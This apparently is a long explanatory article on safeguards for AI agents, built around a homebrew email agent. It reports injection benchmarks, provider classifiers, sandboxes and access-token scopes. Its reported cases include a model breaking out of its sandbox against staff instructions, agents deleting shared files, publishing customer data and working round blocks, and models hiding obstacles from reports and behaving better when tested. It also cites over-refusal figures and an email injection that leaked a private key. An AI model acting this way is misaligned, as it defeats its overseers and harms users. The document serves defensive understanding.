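Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes this training only in general terms. According to the card, the model works through many examples of how OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour apply to real situations, including how to recognise an attempted prompt injection.

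*Learning When to Act or Refuse* gives a more detailed recipe for training an agent to refuse. Its method, MOSAIC, gives the agent an optional safety check before each action and a tool for refusing. During training, the agent attempts each task four times, and another model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt *i* earns 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

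score(*i*) = sum of its points against the other three attempts

An attempt that beats two others and ties with the third scores 2.5 out of 3. The full reward also includes a bonus for correct formatting and a penalty for long answers. The judge only needs to compare two attempts at a time, so nobody has to define safe behaviour for every task in advance.

The effects of training depended on the model. Training halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.18 to 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 1. It made Phi-4 more useful but less cautious. Phi-4 refused 19% of harmless tasks after training, down from 43%, but one kind of injection attack succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%.

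Developers train the model on conflicting instructions from different sources to teach it which ones take priority. The system message ranks above the user's messages, and both rank above text from tools. OpenAI generates many of the attacks used in this training with GPT-Red, an attacking model trained through self-play, where a system improves by competing with other models or copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents this as a way to find weaknesses faster than human testers can. A model that ignored all outside text would be safe but useless, so the model under training must resist the attacks and still finish its legitimate task.

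The ranking depends on labels that the scaffold supplies. If the email agent fetches a message with a tool, the text arrives as a tool result and has low priority. If the builder saves a step by pasting emails into `task`, strangers' text gets the same rank as the owner's, and training is then much less likely to stop the model from following instructions in those emails.

Even with correct labels, a model can follow the wrong source. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that staff had told to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model followed those instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and posted its results on GitHub.

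OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and gave users better tools to inspect the model's actions. The model would keep its training in another scaffold, but not the monitor or the inspection tools. OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed. Better memory also can't restore a rule that compaction has removed from the prompt.

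### Equal skill, unequal safety

Comparing different models in the same scaffold can show how much training matters. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five coding scaffolds. They wrote 212 programming tasks that each contain a trap, such as a software package that secretly sends passwords to a stranger when the agent installs it. A program then checks what actually happened, for example whether a fake password reached the stranger's server.

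An incompetent agent might avoid the trap only because it never gets that far. Each task therefore has a harmless twin with the same work but no trap, and a task counts only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. The attack success rate is

ASR = tasks with harm in at least one of four runs ÷ tasks whose twin the agent always completed

In OpenAI's coding scaffold Codex, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the twins, but the attack success rate was 24.3% for Qwen3.8-Max and 63.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tools, the scaffold's instructions and the loop were the same, so the difference comes from the models. Feng, Xiong and colleagues attribute it to safety training. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training.

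Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model did well. A program did the scoring, which leaves little room for favouritism in individual verdicts, but the researchers could still have favoured the model through their choice of tasks. The smallest Qwen model scored low partly because the researchers tuned the tasks so that it would usually fall into the trap.

Their second finding is that the choice of scaffold matters more for stronger models. Weak models did harm on most tasks in every scaffold, while a stronger model often avoided harm in one scaffold and caused it in another on the same task. The overall rates show the pattern less clearly:

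| Model | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (weak) | 89.4% (OpenCode) | 97.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 8.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% (OpenCode) | 63.6% (Codex) | 7.1 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.5% (OpenCode) | 43.6% (Codex) | 7.1 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) | 48.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 7.8 points |
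| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) | 14.6 points |

Changing the scaffold moved the total no more for most of these strong models than for the weak one. A model that fails nine tasks in ten also has little room to vary from task to task, so the second finding may be partly a ceiling effect. An owner's choice of model usually matters more than their choice of scaffold, but the GLM-5.3 result is a reason not to rely on this.

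A scaffold's instructions can override the caution trained into a model. Codex tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, and in these tests it also told the model that it could not ask for approval. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files. The model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but concluded that the instructions ruled out asking, and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, it concluded that working autonomously didn't mean ignoring safety, and stopped. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and nobody has shown that this wording explains GLM-5.3's poor result in Codex.

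The researchers ran Claude Code without permission checks and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox. The rates are therefore weak evidence about those products with their protections on, but more useful for judging a homebrew agent whose owner has switched the protections off.

### Giving the model a way to refuse

MOSAIC also works to some extent without training, which makes it relevant to people who can't retrain a commercial model. GPT-5 refused none of the harmful agent tasks on its own, but 91% of them with only the safety check and the refusal tool added.

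The harm score among the tasks it did not refuse also rose, from 0.11 to 0.57. This looks as if the check made GPT-5 more dangerous whenever it acted, but the two averages cover different tasks. Without the check, the average includes every task, among them many in which GPT-5 did little or no harm. With the check, only about nine tasks in 100 remain. These are probably the ones that GPT-5 failed to recognise as harmful, so it went ahead and completed them. The total is roughly

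overall harm ≈ share not refused × harm among those = 0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 0.05

which is close to the reported 0.06 and about half of the original 0.11. GPT-5 had left most of the harm undone even when it refused nothing, so the jump in refusals overstates the gain in safety.

The addition also made GPT-5 refuse 24% of the harmless tasks, up from none. Those tasks were designed to differ from the harmful ones only in intent, so an agent that files newsletters would probably refuse far less often. The owner of the email agent could add a refusal tool in a few lines of code, and the agent's program could detect a call to it more easily than a refusal in prose. The tool still wouldn't protect against a harmful task that the model mistakes for a harmless one.

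### Resistance to injected instructions in late 2026

OpenAI tests for direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the system message, and indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in outside material such as an email or a web page. The failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for GPT-6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI's system card covers GPT-6 Astra.

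| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

The indirect column matters more for a homebrew agent. Its owner usually writes both the system message and the chat messages and has no reason to attack either, but strangers write the emails. On that measure, GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, although both belong to the same generation. An owner who picks a cheaper model from the same family may lose much of the protection.

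These percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's own test environments, not the chance that somebody will break into a real inbox. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. An outside test found a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to break them, tried 1,810 attacks collected in those contests. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, an improvement of three or four times, compared with 18 times in OpenAI's own figures. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so a homebrew scaffold may not get the full benefit.

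Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed at least once. VentureBeat reports figures from an Anthropic system card of February 2026, in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. The chance of success rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent, in which case one would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%, so part of the protection came from outside the model's ordinary behaviour.

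Models are getting much better at resisting indirect attacks. In V3AST-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 fell for them 40.4 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6 on the tasks where the two could be compared. But in a contest that Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. So even 0.21% is a reason to keep the email agent's approval step before it sends anything.

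### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A model may also overstep without an attacker, because a forbidden shortcut is the easiest way to finish a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

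The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

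The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an owner is better off looking up the exact model than trusting a company's name. With only 25 scenarios, small differences near the top mean little. The best scores may also make models look somewhat safer than they are, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

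### What the model cannot know

A model can't learn from training what a particular owner has authorised, as Yue's rule about deletions showed, so it has to guess unless the scaffold includes the owner's wishes in the prompt.

The same applies to technical limits. In one V3AST-Bench run, an agent correctly suspected that a program was malicious and tested it on copied files in a folder that it called a sandbox. But the agent was wrong about its own permissions. The folder didn't restrict what the program could reach, and the program wrote ten junk files into the real workspace.

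Two of OpenAI's tests suggest that agents are less likely to work around a block when a message explicitly tells them not to. In the first, another model blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the block, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. In the second, the agent met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and had to infer that it should stop. Astra looked for a way round in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. The tests differed in other ways too, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, explicit wording is easy to add to a homebrew scaffold. When the email agent's code rejects a deletion, it can return a message saying that the owner has not authorised this and that the agent should not try another route, instead of a bare error.

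### Fixes that stay in the vendor's scaffold

Vendors give their own agents instructions about when to ask permission, and a homebrew agent doesn't receive them automatically. OpenAI's confirmation policy lists the cases in which an agent must stop and ask, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI trains its models to follow the policy, but the policy's text is in the prompt. OpenAI measured the text's effect by testing models with and without it in simulated workplaces with many ambiguous instructions and easily confused files.

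| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

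OpenAI describes the version with the policy as the default for users, but someone who calls the model from a new script presumably starts without the policy. Leaving it out would more than double the rate of unwanted outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It makes little difference for GPT-6 Astra, because training already prevents most of these outcomes.

Newer models can still need such instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often finished a task without mentioning an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Because those instructions are in the scaffold, the same model in a homebrew script will still have the problem unless the builder writes similar ones. The email agent, for example, might report that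 it sorted the inbox without mentioning that it couldn't open 40 of the messages.

The builder could add a line to the system message telling the agent to end each run by listing everything it skipped, failed to open or did differently from the request. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a line works outside Codex, so the owner should test it by making one message unreadable and checking whether the list mentions it.

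OpenAI's products also include a standard developer prompt against deceptive reports. OpenAI's published deception tests omit that prompt, so their conditions are closer to those of a homebrew scaffold. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Copying a vendor's whole prompt is not safe. Along with any useful lines about reporting, the Codex prompt includes the instruction to keep going, but an email agent needs permission to stop. Vendors can also revise their instructions when they release a model. If the owner of a homebrew scaffold upgrades by changing only the model's name in `call_model`, the new model will run with instructions written for the old model's faults.

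## What the model's provider can see and stop

Some safeguards run on the provider's servers, outside both the model and the scaffold. Unless the model runs locally, every call passes through those servers, where the provider can screen the text, send the request to a different model or close the account. A short homebrew script goes through the same checks as a commercial product, but the provider can act only on what reaches its servers.

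### One request from the email agent

Suppose the email agent opens a message from a hotel and decides to delete it. The provider sees the model request the deletion, but the scaffold carries it out, so the deletion happens between the owner's computer and the mail service.

| Part of the run | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| System message, task and saved notes | Whatever the scaffold puts in the prompt |
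| Tools | Names and descriptions, but not the code behind them |
| Emails the agent has opened | Their text, as tool results |
| The model's tool call | All of it, including which message to delete |
| Carrying out the call | Only the result that the scaffold reports |
| The owner's approval | Nothing, unless the scaffold adds it to the prompt |
| Other programs and scheduled jobs on the machine | Nothing |
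| The account | Its key, its payment details and any past requests the provider has stored |

If the scaffold reports that it moved the hotel's message, the provider can't check whether it did. The provider also can't tell a test inbox from a real one unless something in the text indicates which it is.

### Classifiers and routing

A classifier is a separate AI system that examines requests or answers for signs of misuse. Unlike a trained refusal, it doesn't leave the decision to the main model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

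Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad at first, so they also catch harmless requests. Anthropic later explained that a broad biology classifier let it release the model while it worked on a more precise one. An outside bug bounty found no universal method for getting past the classifiers in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

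Evidence from actual use is weaker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes only one case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, a distillation case. But Fable was available for only part of that period, and the report includes only notable misuse that Anthropic detected.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. An email agent could therefore trigger a block just by filing a security newsletter that quotes attack code.

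In Anthropic's own apps, another model then takes over automatically and the user sees a notice. Someone who calls the API from a script has to set this up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the script otherwise gets a normal response rather than an error, with the stop reason "refusal" and often no content. The short execution loop described earlier stops whenever a reply has no tool call, so it would treat the refusal as the end of the job. The owner would find half the inbox unsorted, with no error message. To prevent this, the code should check the stop reason and tell the owner which message the agent was handling.

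Turning on automatic fallback solves this problem but can change which model sorts the rest of the mail. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. One newsletter that triggers a fallback could move most of a morning's run to a model the owner has never tested in this scaffold. The response includes the model's name, so the scaffold can log it.

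To make distillation harder, Anthropic's classifiers may also decline requests that ask a model to write out its internal reasoning. The wording that triggers this can be in a scaffold's system message, a skill or a tool description. An owner who asks for a running log of the model's reasoning to supervise the agent more closely may therefore get refusals. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or a summary of the actions taken.

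Routing is easier to accept when it is visible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an Anthropic launch document, according to which one group of safeguards, aimed at the development of competing models, would weaken Fable's answers without telling the user. Anthropic's help page now lists this category among those with a visible fallback. The change matters even to people who never build models, because they can't interpret a test of their agent if the provider may have secretly weakened some of the model's answers.

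### Monitoring accounts

A single request may look harmless even when the account's overall activity doesn't. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. The number doesn't show what share of misuse the company finds, because nobody knows how much it misses.

One case in Anthropic's threat report shows why account-level evidence is necessary. An app studio ran a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The system message looked like one for an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few sampled conversations, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic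 banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies.

OpenAI also runs additional checks when an account has recently made many requests that look risky. These checks can temporarily apply to every request the account sends to certain models. If an owner studies malware in the evening using the same account as their email agent, the agent might be slower the next morning.

If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises companies to send a separate identifier for each user, so that one user's behaviour needn't cut off the whole organisation. This hardly helps someone working alone, because their research, experiments and email agent would probably share an account. When a request fails because OpenAI has revoked access, the scaffold should stop and notify the owner rather than switch to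 a model that is still available.

Account monitoring can also miss an intruder who uses a stolen key. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The provider sees such requests coming from the legitimate customer's account. A homebrew owner who keeps a key in an unencrypted configuration file could also have it stolen and misused, and might learn about it from a bill or a suspension. Anthropic also lists prompt injection of OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic attackers, but doesn't say how common it is.

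### Identity checks for stronger capabilities

Some capabilities help both defenders and attackers, so a provider may want to know who is asking. OpenAI offers two levels of trusted access for cybersecurity work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, both of which reduce refusals on certain models. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only approved organisations can apply for Red. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so a person working alone normally can't get reduced refusals on them.

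An individual's eligibility for access from OpenAI depends partly on identity verification and hardware security keys. Approved applicants can use the access only for their own authorised work and can't resell it or pass it on. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners.

These checks keep the most dangerous hacking abilities out of most homebrew scaffolds, but they don't make an approved user's scaffold any safer. OpenAI says that trusted access doesn't configure the user's tools or environment, and advises developers to review each sensitive tool call themselves before running it.

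### Why accidents get through

An accidental deletion usually contains nothing for these safeguards to detect. Two owners' agents might each ask to move 300 old messages to the trash. One owner approved the clean-up by clicking a button in the scaffold, while the other had told the agent to wait, but the agent lost that instruction when its context was compacted. If the scaffold doesn't report the click, the two requests can be identical word for word, in which case no classifier can tell them apart.

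A provider that stores earlier requests could in principle look for the lost rule there, but nothing in the documentation suggests that misuse classifiers do this. Anthropic's refusal categories are cyber harm, biological harm, developing competing models, extracting reasoning, and a general category for other areas of its usage policy. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds examples for longer and more independent work, as well as controls for agents that take physical actions. An owner whose agent mistakenly empties the owner's own inbox doesn't appear to break any rule described there.

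Even where the text does contain some clue, a filter for mistakes would have a problem with false alarms. If a share *h* of deletions are mistakes, and the filter catches a share *s* of the mistakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other deletions, then the chance that a flagged deletion is really a mistake is

P(mistake | flagged) = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, and that the filter catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 97% of the flagged deletions would then be ones the owner wanted, so a provider would hesitate to block on such evidence. The same arithmetic applies to misuse classifiers, but providers can tolerate more false alarms there because most people never ask for working attack code and one missed attack can harm many others.

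An approval check in the scaffold avoids this problem, because the owner knows what they authorised.

### Spending limits and services the provider runs

A limit on spending or requests works without anyone having to judge content. It would have helped the OpenClaw user mentioned earlier, who lost about two million tokens to an overnight loop. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost between $20 and $100. Rate limits also slow such a loop, and on Anthropic's API even declined requests count towards them.

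Cost is a poor measure of damage, however. A tool call that deletes 1,000 messages uses about 10,000 output tokens, which cost 50 cents, if each message's identifier is ten tokens long. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop the agent from doing its work.

The provider can see more when it runs part of the scaffold itself. If a web search runs on its servers, the provider knows what the tool returned without relying on the scaffold's report. If compaction runs there, the provider has the history from before and after, and could at least check whether the user's rules were kept. Neither arrangement lets the provider see a click on the owner's computer.

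Server-side records can help the owner too. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces, or step-by-step records of a run, for its API and for Managed Agents, its service for running agents. An agent on the owner's machine would have a harder time altering these records than a local log, provided the owner stores them where the agent can't reach them. But Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a version of Managed Agents, still in private beta, that customers can run in their own environment. An agent's tools may therefore run outside the provider's machines even when the owner uses the provider's agent service.

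### Using a subscription in someone else's scaffold

Many people already pay a fixed monthly price for a chat subscription and would like to use it for their agent instead of an API key, which is normally billed by the token. In 2026 the three largest American providers took different positions on this use of subscriptions, and Anthropic changed its position more than once.

In February, Google suspended OpenClaw users who had logged in through Antigravity, its coding platform. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* attributes the suspensions to strain on Google's servers and worse service for other users. In the forum post *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one customer quotes a support reply that cited a "zero tolerance policy". On 27 February, Google restored the accounts but kept the ban on using OpenClaw this way. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports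 that Google's updated rules explicitly prohibit using OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code with an Antigravity login, and recommend an API key for such tools.

Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its flat-rate plans on 4 April. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. In May, Anthropic said outside tools could return with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic paused that change on 15 June, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that use in third-party apps still counts towards ordinary subscription limits.

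The rules remain hard to apply to OpenClaw. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their apps or sending requests through their users' plans, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. An owner who writes a private script with Anthropic's development kit seems to be within the rules. Someone who logs in to another developer's scaffold is less clearly within them, even though Anthropic counts third-party use towards the plan.

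OpenAI instead let people use ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor with its own agent, worked with OpenAI on a similar login and advertised it as a way to use "your harness of choice". The Next Web interprets OpenAI's decision as an attempt to make ChatGPT the default model for OpenClaw users.

The cost argument for restrictions is credible, since an agent can make thousands of calls a day and providers price subscriptions for a person typing. Critics object that a provider can use the same rule to favour its own agent. In *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity*, a paying Google customer complained that the terms were unclear and that Google blocked open-source programs while allowing official extensions that log in the same way. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers, but he was working for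 OpenAI by then.

Both motives may have played a part. The rules don't make agents safer, because they allow the same scaffold with the same access to an inbox once its owner pays by the token. They do create a practical risk for the email agent. The personal website DeepakNess relays one user's claim to have lost an entire Google account after connecting Gmail to OpenClaw. An owner can avoid this danger by not logging in to the model with the account that holds the mail.

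### Where the provider sees little or nothing

Some customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. This protects confidential text but removes the history needed to recognise an attack spread over many requests. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI warns that it may limit these customers' access to its more permissive cyber models, because it can see less of the user and the purpose. Anthropic goes further by keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and its other models of that class for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it.

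That promise has to cover people who never agreed to have their messages stored. If the email agent uses Fable 5, every message it opens may stay on Anthropic's servers for a month, including a friend's medical news. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers withheld their private test questions because of this retention rule.

Resellers also limit what the provider can see, because requests arrive under the reseller's account instead of the user's. In its threat report, Anthropic also accuses two Chinese AI companies of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude. According to the report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days from people who thought they were using its Kimi models, and DeepSeek sent Claude Opus requests from selected users of coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Anthropic competes with both companies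 and is the only source for these claims. If they are true, some scaffold owners sent private data to a company they hadn't chosen, and their tests of "DeepSeek" or "Kimi" partly measured Claude.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may have no provider. Someone who runs one at home has no outside classifier, no identity check and no account to suspend. The developer also can't withdraw the model later. By contrast, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, after a US government directive.

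Open-weight models are good enough for this to matter. In July 2026, Rescorla estimated that the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, had historically been about six months to a year behind the leading closed models. Some measurements showed GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 competing with the leaders on certain tasks. Given how often new models came out that autumn, the gap may have changed somewhat by December. The most capable open-weight models need specialised hardware, so a model that runs on an ordinary laptop will be further behind.

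For the email agent, losing the provider's misuse checks matters little, since they would rarely have prevented an accident. Running the model locally also means the mail never has to leave the house. The greater concern is that the smaller model may be easier to mislead with an injected instruction, so the owner should test for this before giving it the send tool.

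## What operating systems, agent frameworks and online services can limit

A model run without a provider still acts through an operating system, a scaffold and a mail service, and each can block an action regardless of what the model outputs. OpenClaw's security documentation recommends relying on such limits, in line with the best practice Rescorla describes.

### Sandboxes and separate user accounts

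According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, its standard sandbox has no network access, can't change system files and runs without administrator rights.

Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes two demonstrations that show what a sandbox can and can't prevent. Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI, emailed hidden instructions to an inbox connected to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key stored on the computer. Running the agent in a sandbox that didn't contain the key would have prevented the theft. In the other demonstration, a Reddit user's email made the agent leak messages from the inbox. A sandbox wouldn't have prevented that, because an email agent needs access to the mail.

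Running the agent under a separate user account on the same computer is a simpler barrier. The operating system keeps the agent out of the owner's private files if the file permissions are set correctly. The agent can't attach a document from the owner's folders to a reply until the owner copies it somewhere the agent can read. This restriction is a much bigger drawback for an agent that is supposed to organise the owner's documents than for one that files newsletters.

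Either barrier protects only against code that runs behind it. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the gateway, the central process that holds the passwords and connections, so a sandbox for the agent's commands doesn't contain a malicious plugin. These limits also work only if the agent can't change them. OpenClaw blocks the agent's settings tool from loosening the rules on running commands, but a command that runs outside the sandbox with the owner's rights could presumably edit the settings file directly.

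### Network limits

A firewall can restrict the agent's computer to a short list of destinations. The email agent needs only two, the mail service and the model's provider. If a skill's script tries to upload files to a stranger's server, the connection fails. The restriction also prevents the agent from looking anything up on the web or following an unsubscribe link.

Even when its network access is limited, an agent that can send email can still send data out through the mail service. A home firewall also doesn't cover web searches that run on the provider's servers. Network limits therefore work well against malicious scripts but poorly against a misled model that can send messages.

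Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, go further and propose running every tool call in a short-lived container with restricted outgoing connections. They present this as a theoretical design, so it does not show how much such limits help in practice.

### Access tokens

An access token is a string that a service issues to let a program log in without the owner's password. The token's scope lists what the program may do, and the service checks it at every request. If the scope doesn't include deletion, a mail service rejects a delete request even if the model, the scaffold and the owner's written rules have all failed.

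How useful this is depends on which scopes the service offers. These are some of the choices at Google and Microsoft:

| Scope | Read | File messages | Delete | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, read-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gmail, "modify" | Yes | Yes | To the trash only | Yes |
| Gmail, full access | Yes | Yes | Permanently | Yes |
| Outlook, "Mail.Read" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outlook, "Mail.ReadWrite" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

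None of these scopes exactly fits the email agent, which should file messages and write drafts but not send or delete anything without approval. The Gmail scope that allows filing also allows sending, and the Outlook scope that blocks sending still allows deletion. A read-only token prevents sending and deletion, but the agent could then only report which messages it would have moved.

An owner can restrict the agent to permitted actions with a small program that holds the mail service's token and offers the agent only those actions. The program should run under a different user account from the agent's so that the agent can't read the token. An agent that can run commands and read the token could contact the mail service directly, even if the scaffold's tool list leaves out the send tool.

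OpenClaw also suggests using a separate reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, to summarise outside text for the main agent. An instruction in a stranger's email then first reaches a model that can't act on it. The summary could still repeat the instruction, and it may leave out details the main agent needs for a good reply.

### Reversible actions

A mail service can make deletion reversible by moving messages to a trash folder first. Gmail keeps them there for 30 days. An agent with the "modify" scope can't permanently delete them sooner, so the owner has time to recover messages it deleted by mistake or on a stranger's instruction. The main drawback is that unwanted mail takes up space for another month.

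But the owner has to notice within those 30 days. Someone who looks for a tax letter after six weeks will be too late. The agent could instead move junk to an ordinary folder, and a script that doesn't use a model could empty it after a year.

Nobody can reliably take back an email once it is sent, but a scaffold can delay sending it. If the code holds each message for an hour, the owner has time to cancel a bad one, but replies also go out later. The delay is of little use if the owner is asleep for that hour.

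### Spending and action caps

A spending cap stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. Since 1,000 deletions can cost less than a dollar, the scaffold should also count actions:

```
if steps > 500 or spent > 5 or trashed > 50: stop
```

If the code applies the last limit per day and keeps the count between runs, it also bounds the damage from deletions:

messages at risk = daily limit × days until the owner notices

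With a daily limit of 50 and a weekly check, at most 350 messages are at risk, and all of them are still in the trash. But the agent will stop partway through a holiday backlog, so the code should notify the owner of the reason.

OpenClaw's July release notes (2026) describe a page that shows estimated spending and the budgets that providers report. Such a page helps an owner choose a spending limit, but it won't stop an agent stuck in a loop while the owner is asleep.

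### Scanning skills

OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, has scanned new skills since 7 February 2026, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. OpenClaw explains in its announcement that ClawHub packs each skill into a file, computes the file's fingerprint and looks it up in the database of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the file, its language model examines the whole skill, including instructions and scripts. ClawHub approves skills rated harmless, puts a warning on those rated suspicious and blocks downloads of those rated malicious. It repeats the scans daily.

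Scanning is most useful against known malware and scripts whose behavior doesn't match their description. It complements models like Opus 4.6, which resisted harmful instructions in skills but not harmful code. OpenClaw warns that scanning may miss a skill whose harmful content is written in ordinary language. Researchers also reported new malicious skills in the summer, months after scanning began. Scanning reduces usefulness only slightly, mainly through occasional false alarms, but a clean result may make an owner less careful.

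Scanning does little for an email agent that needs no skills, and the owner of such an agent is safer not installing any.

### What could still go wrong with the email agent

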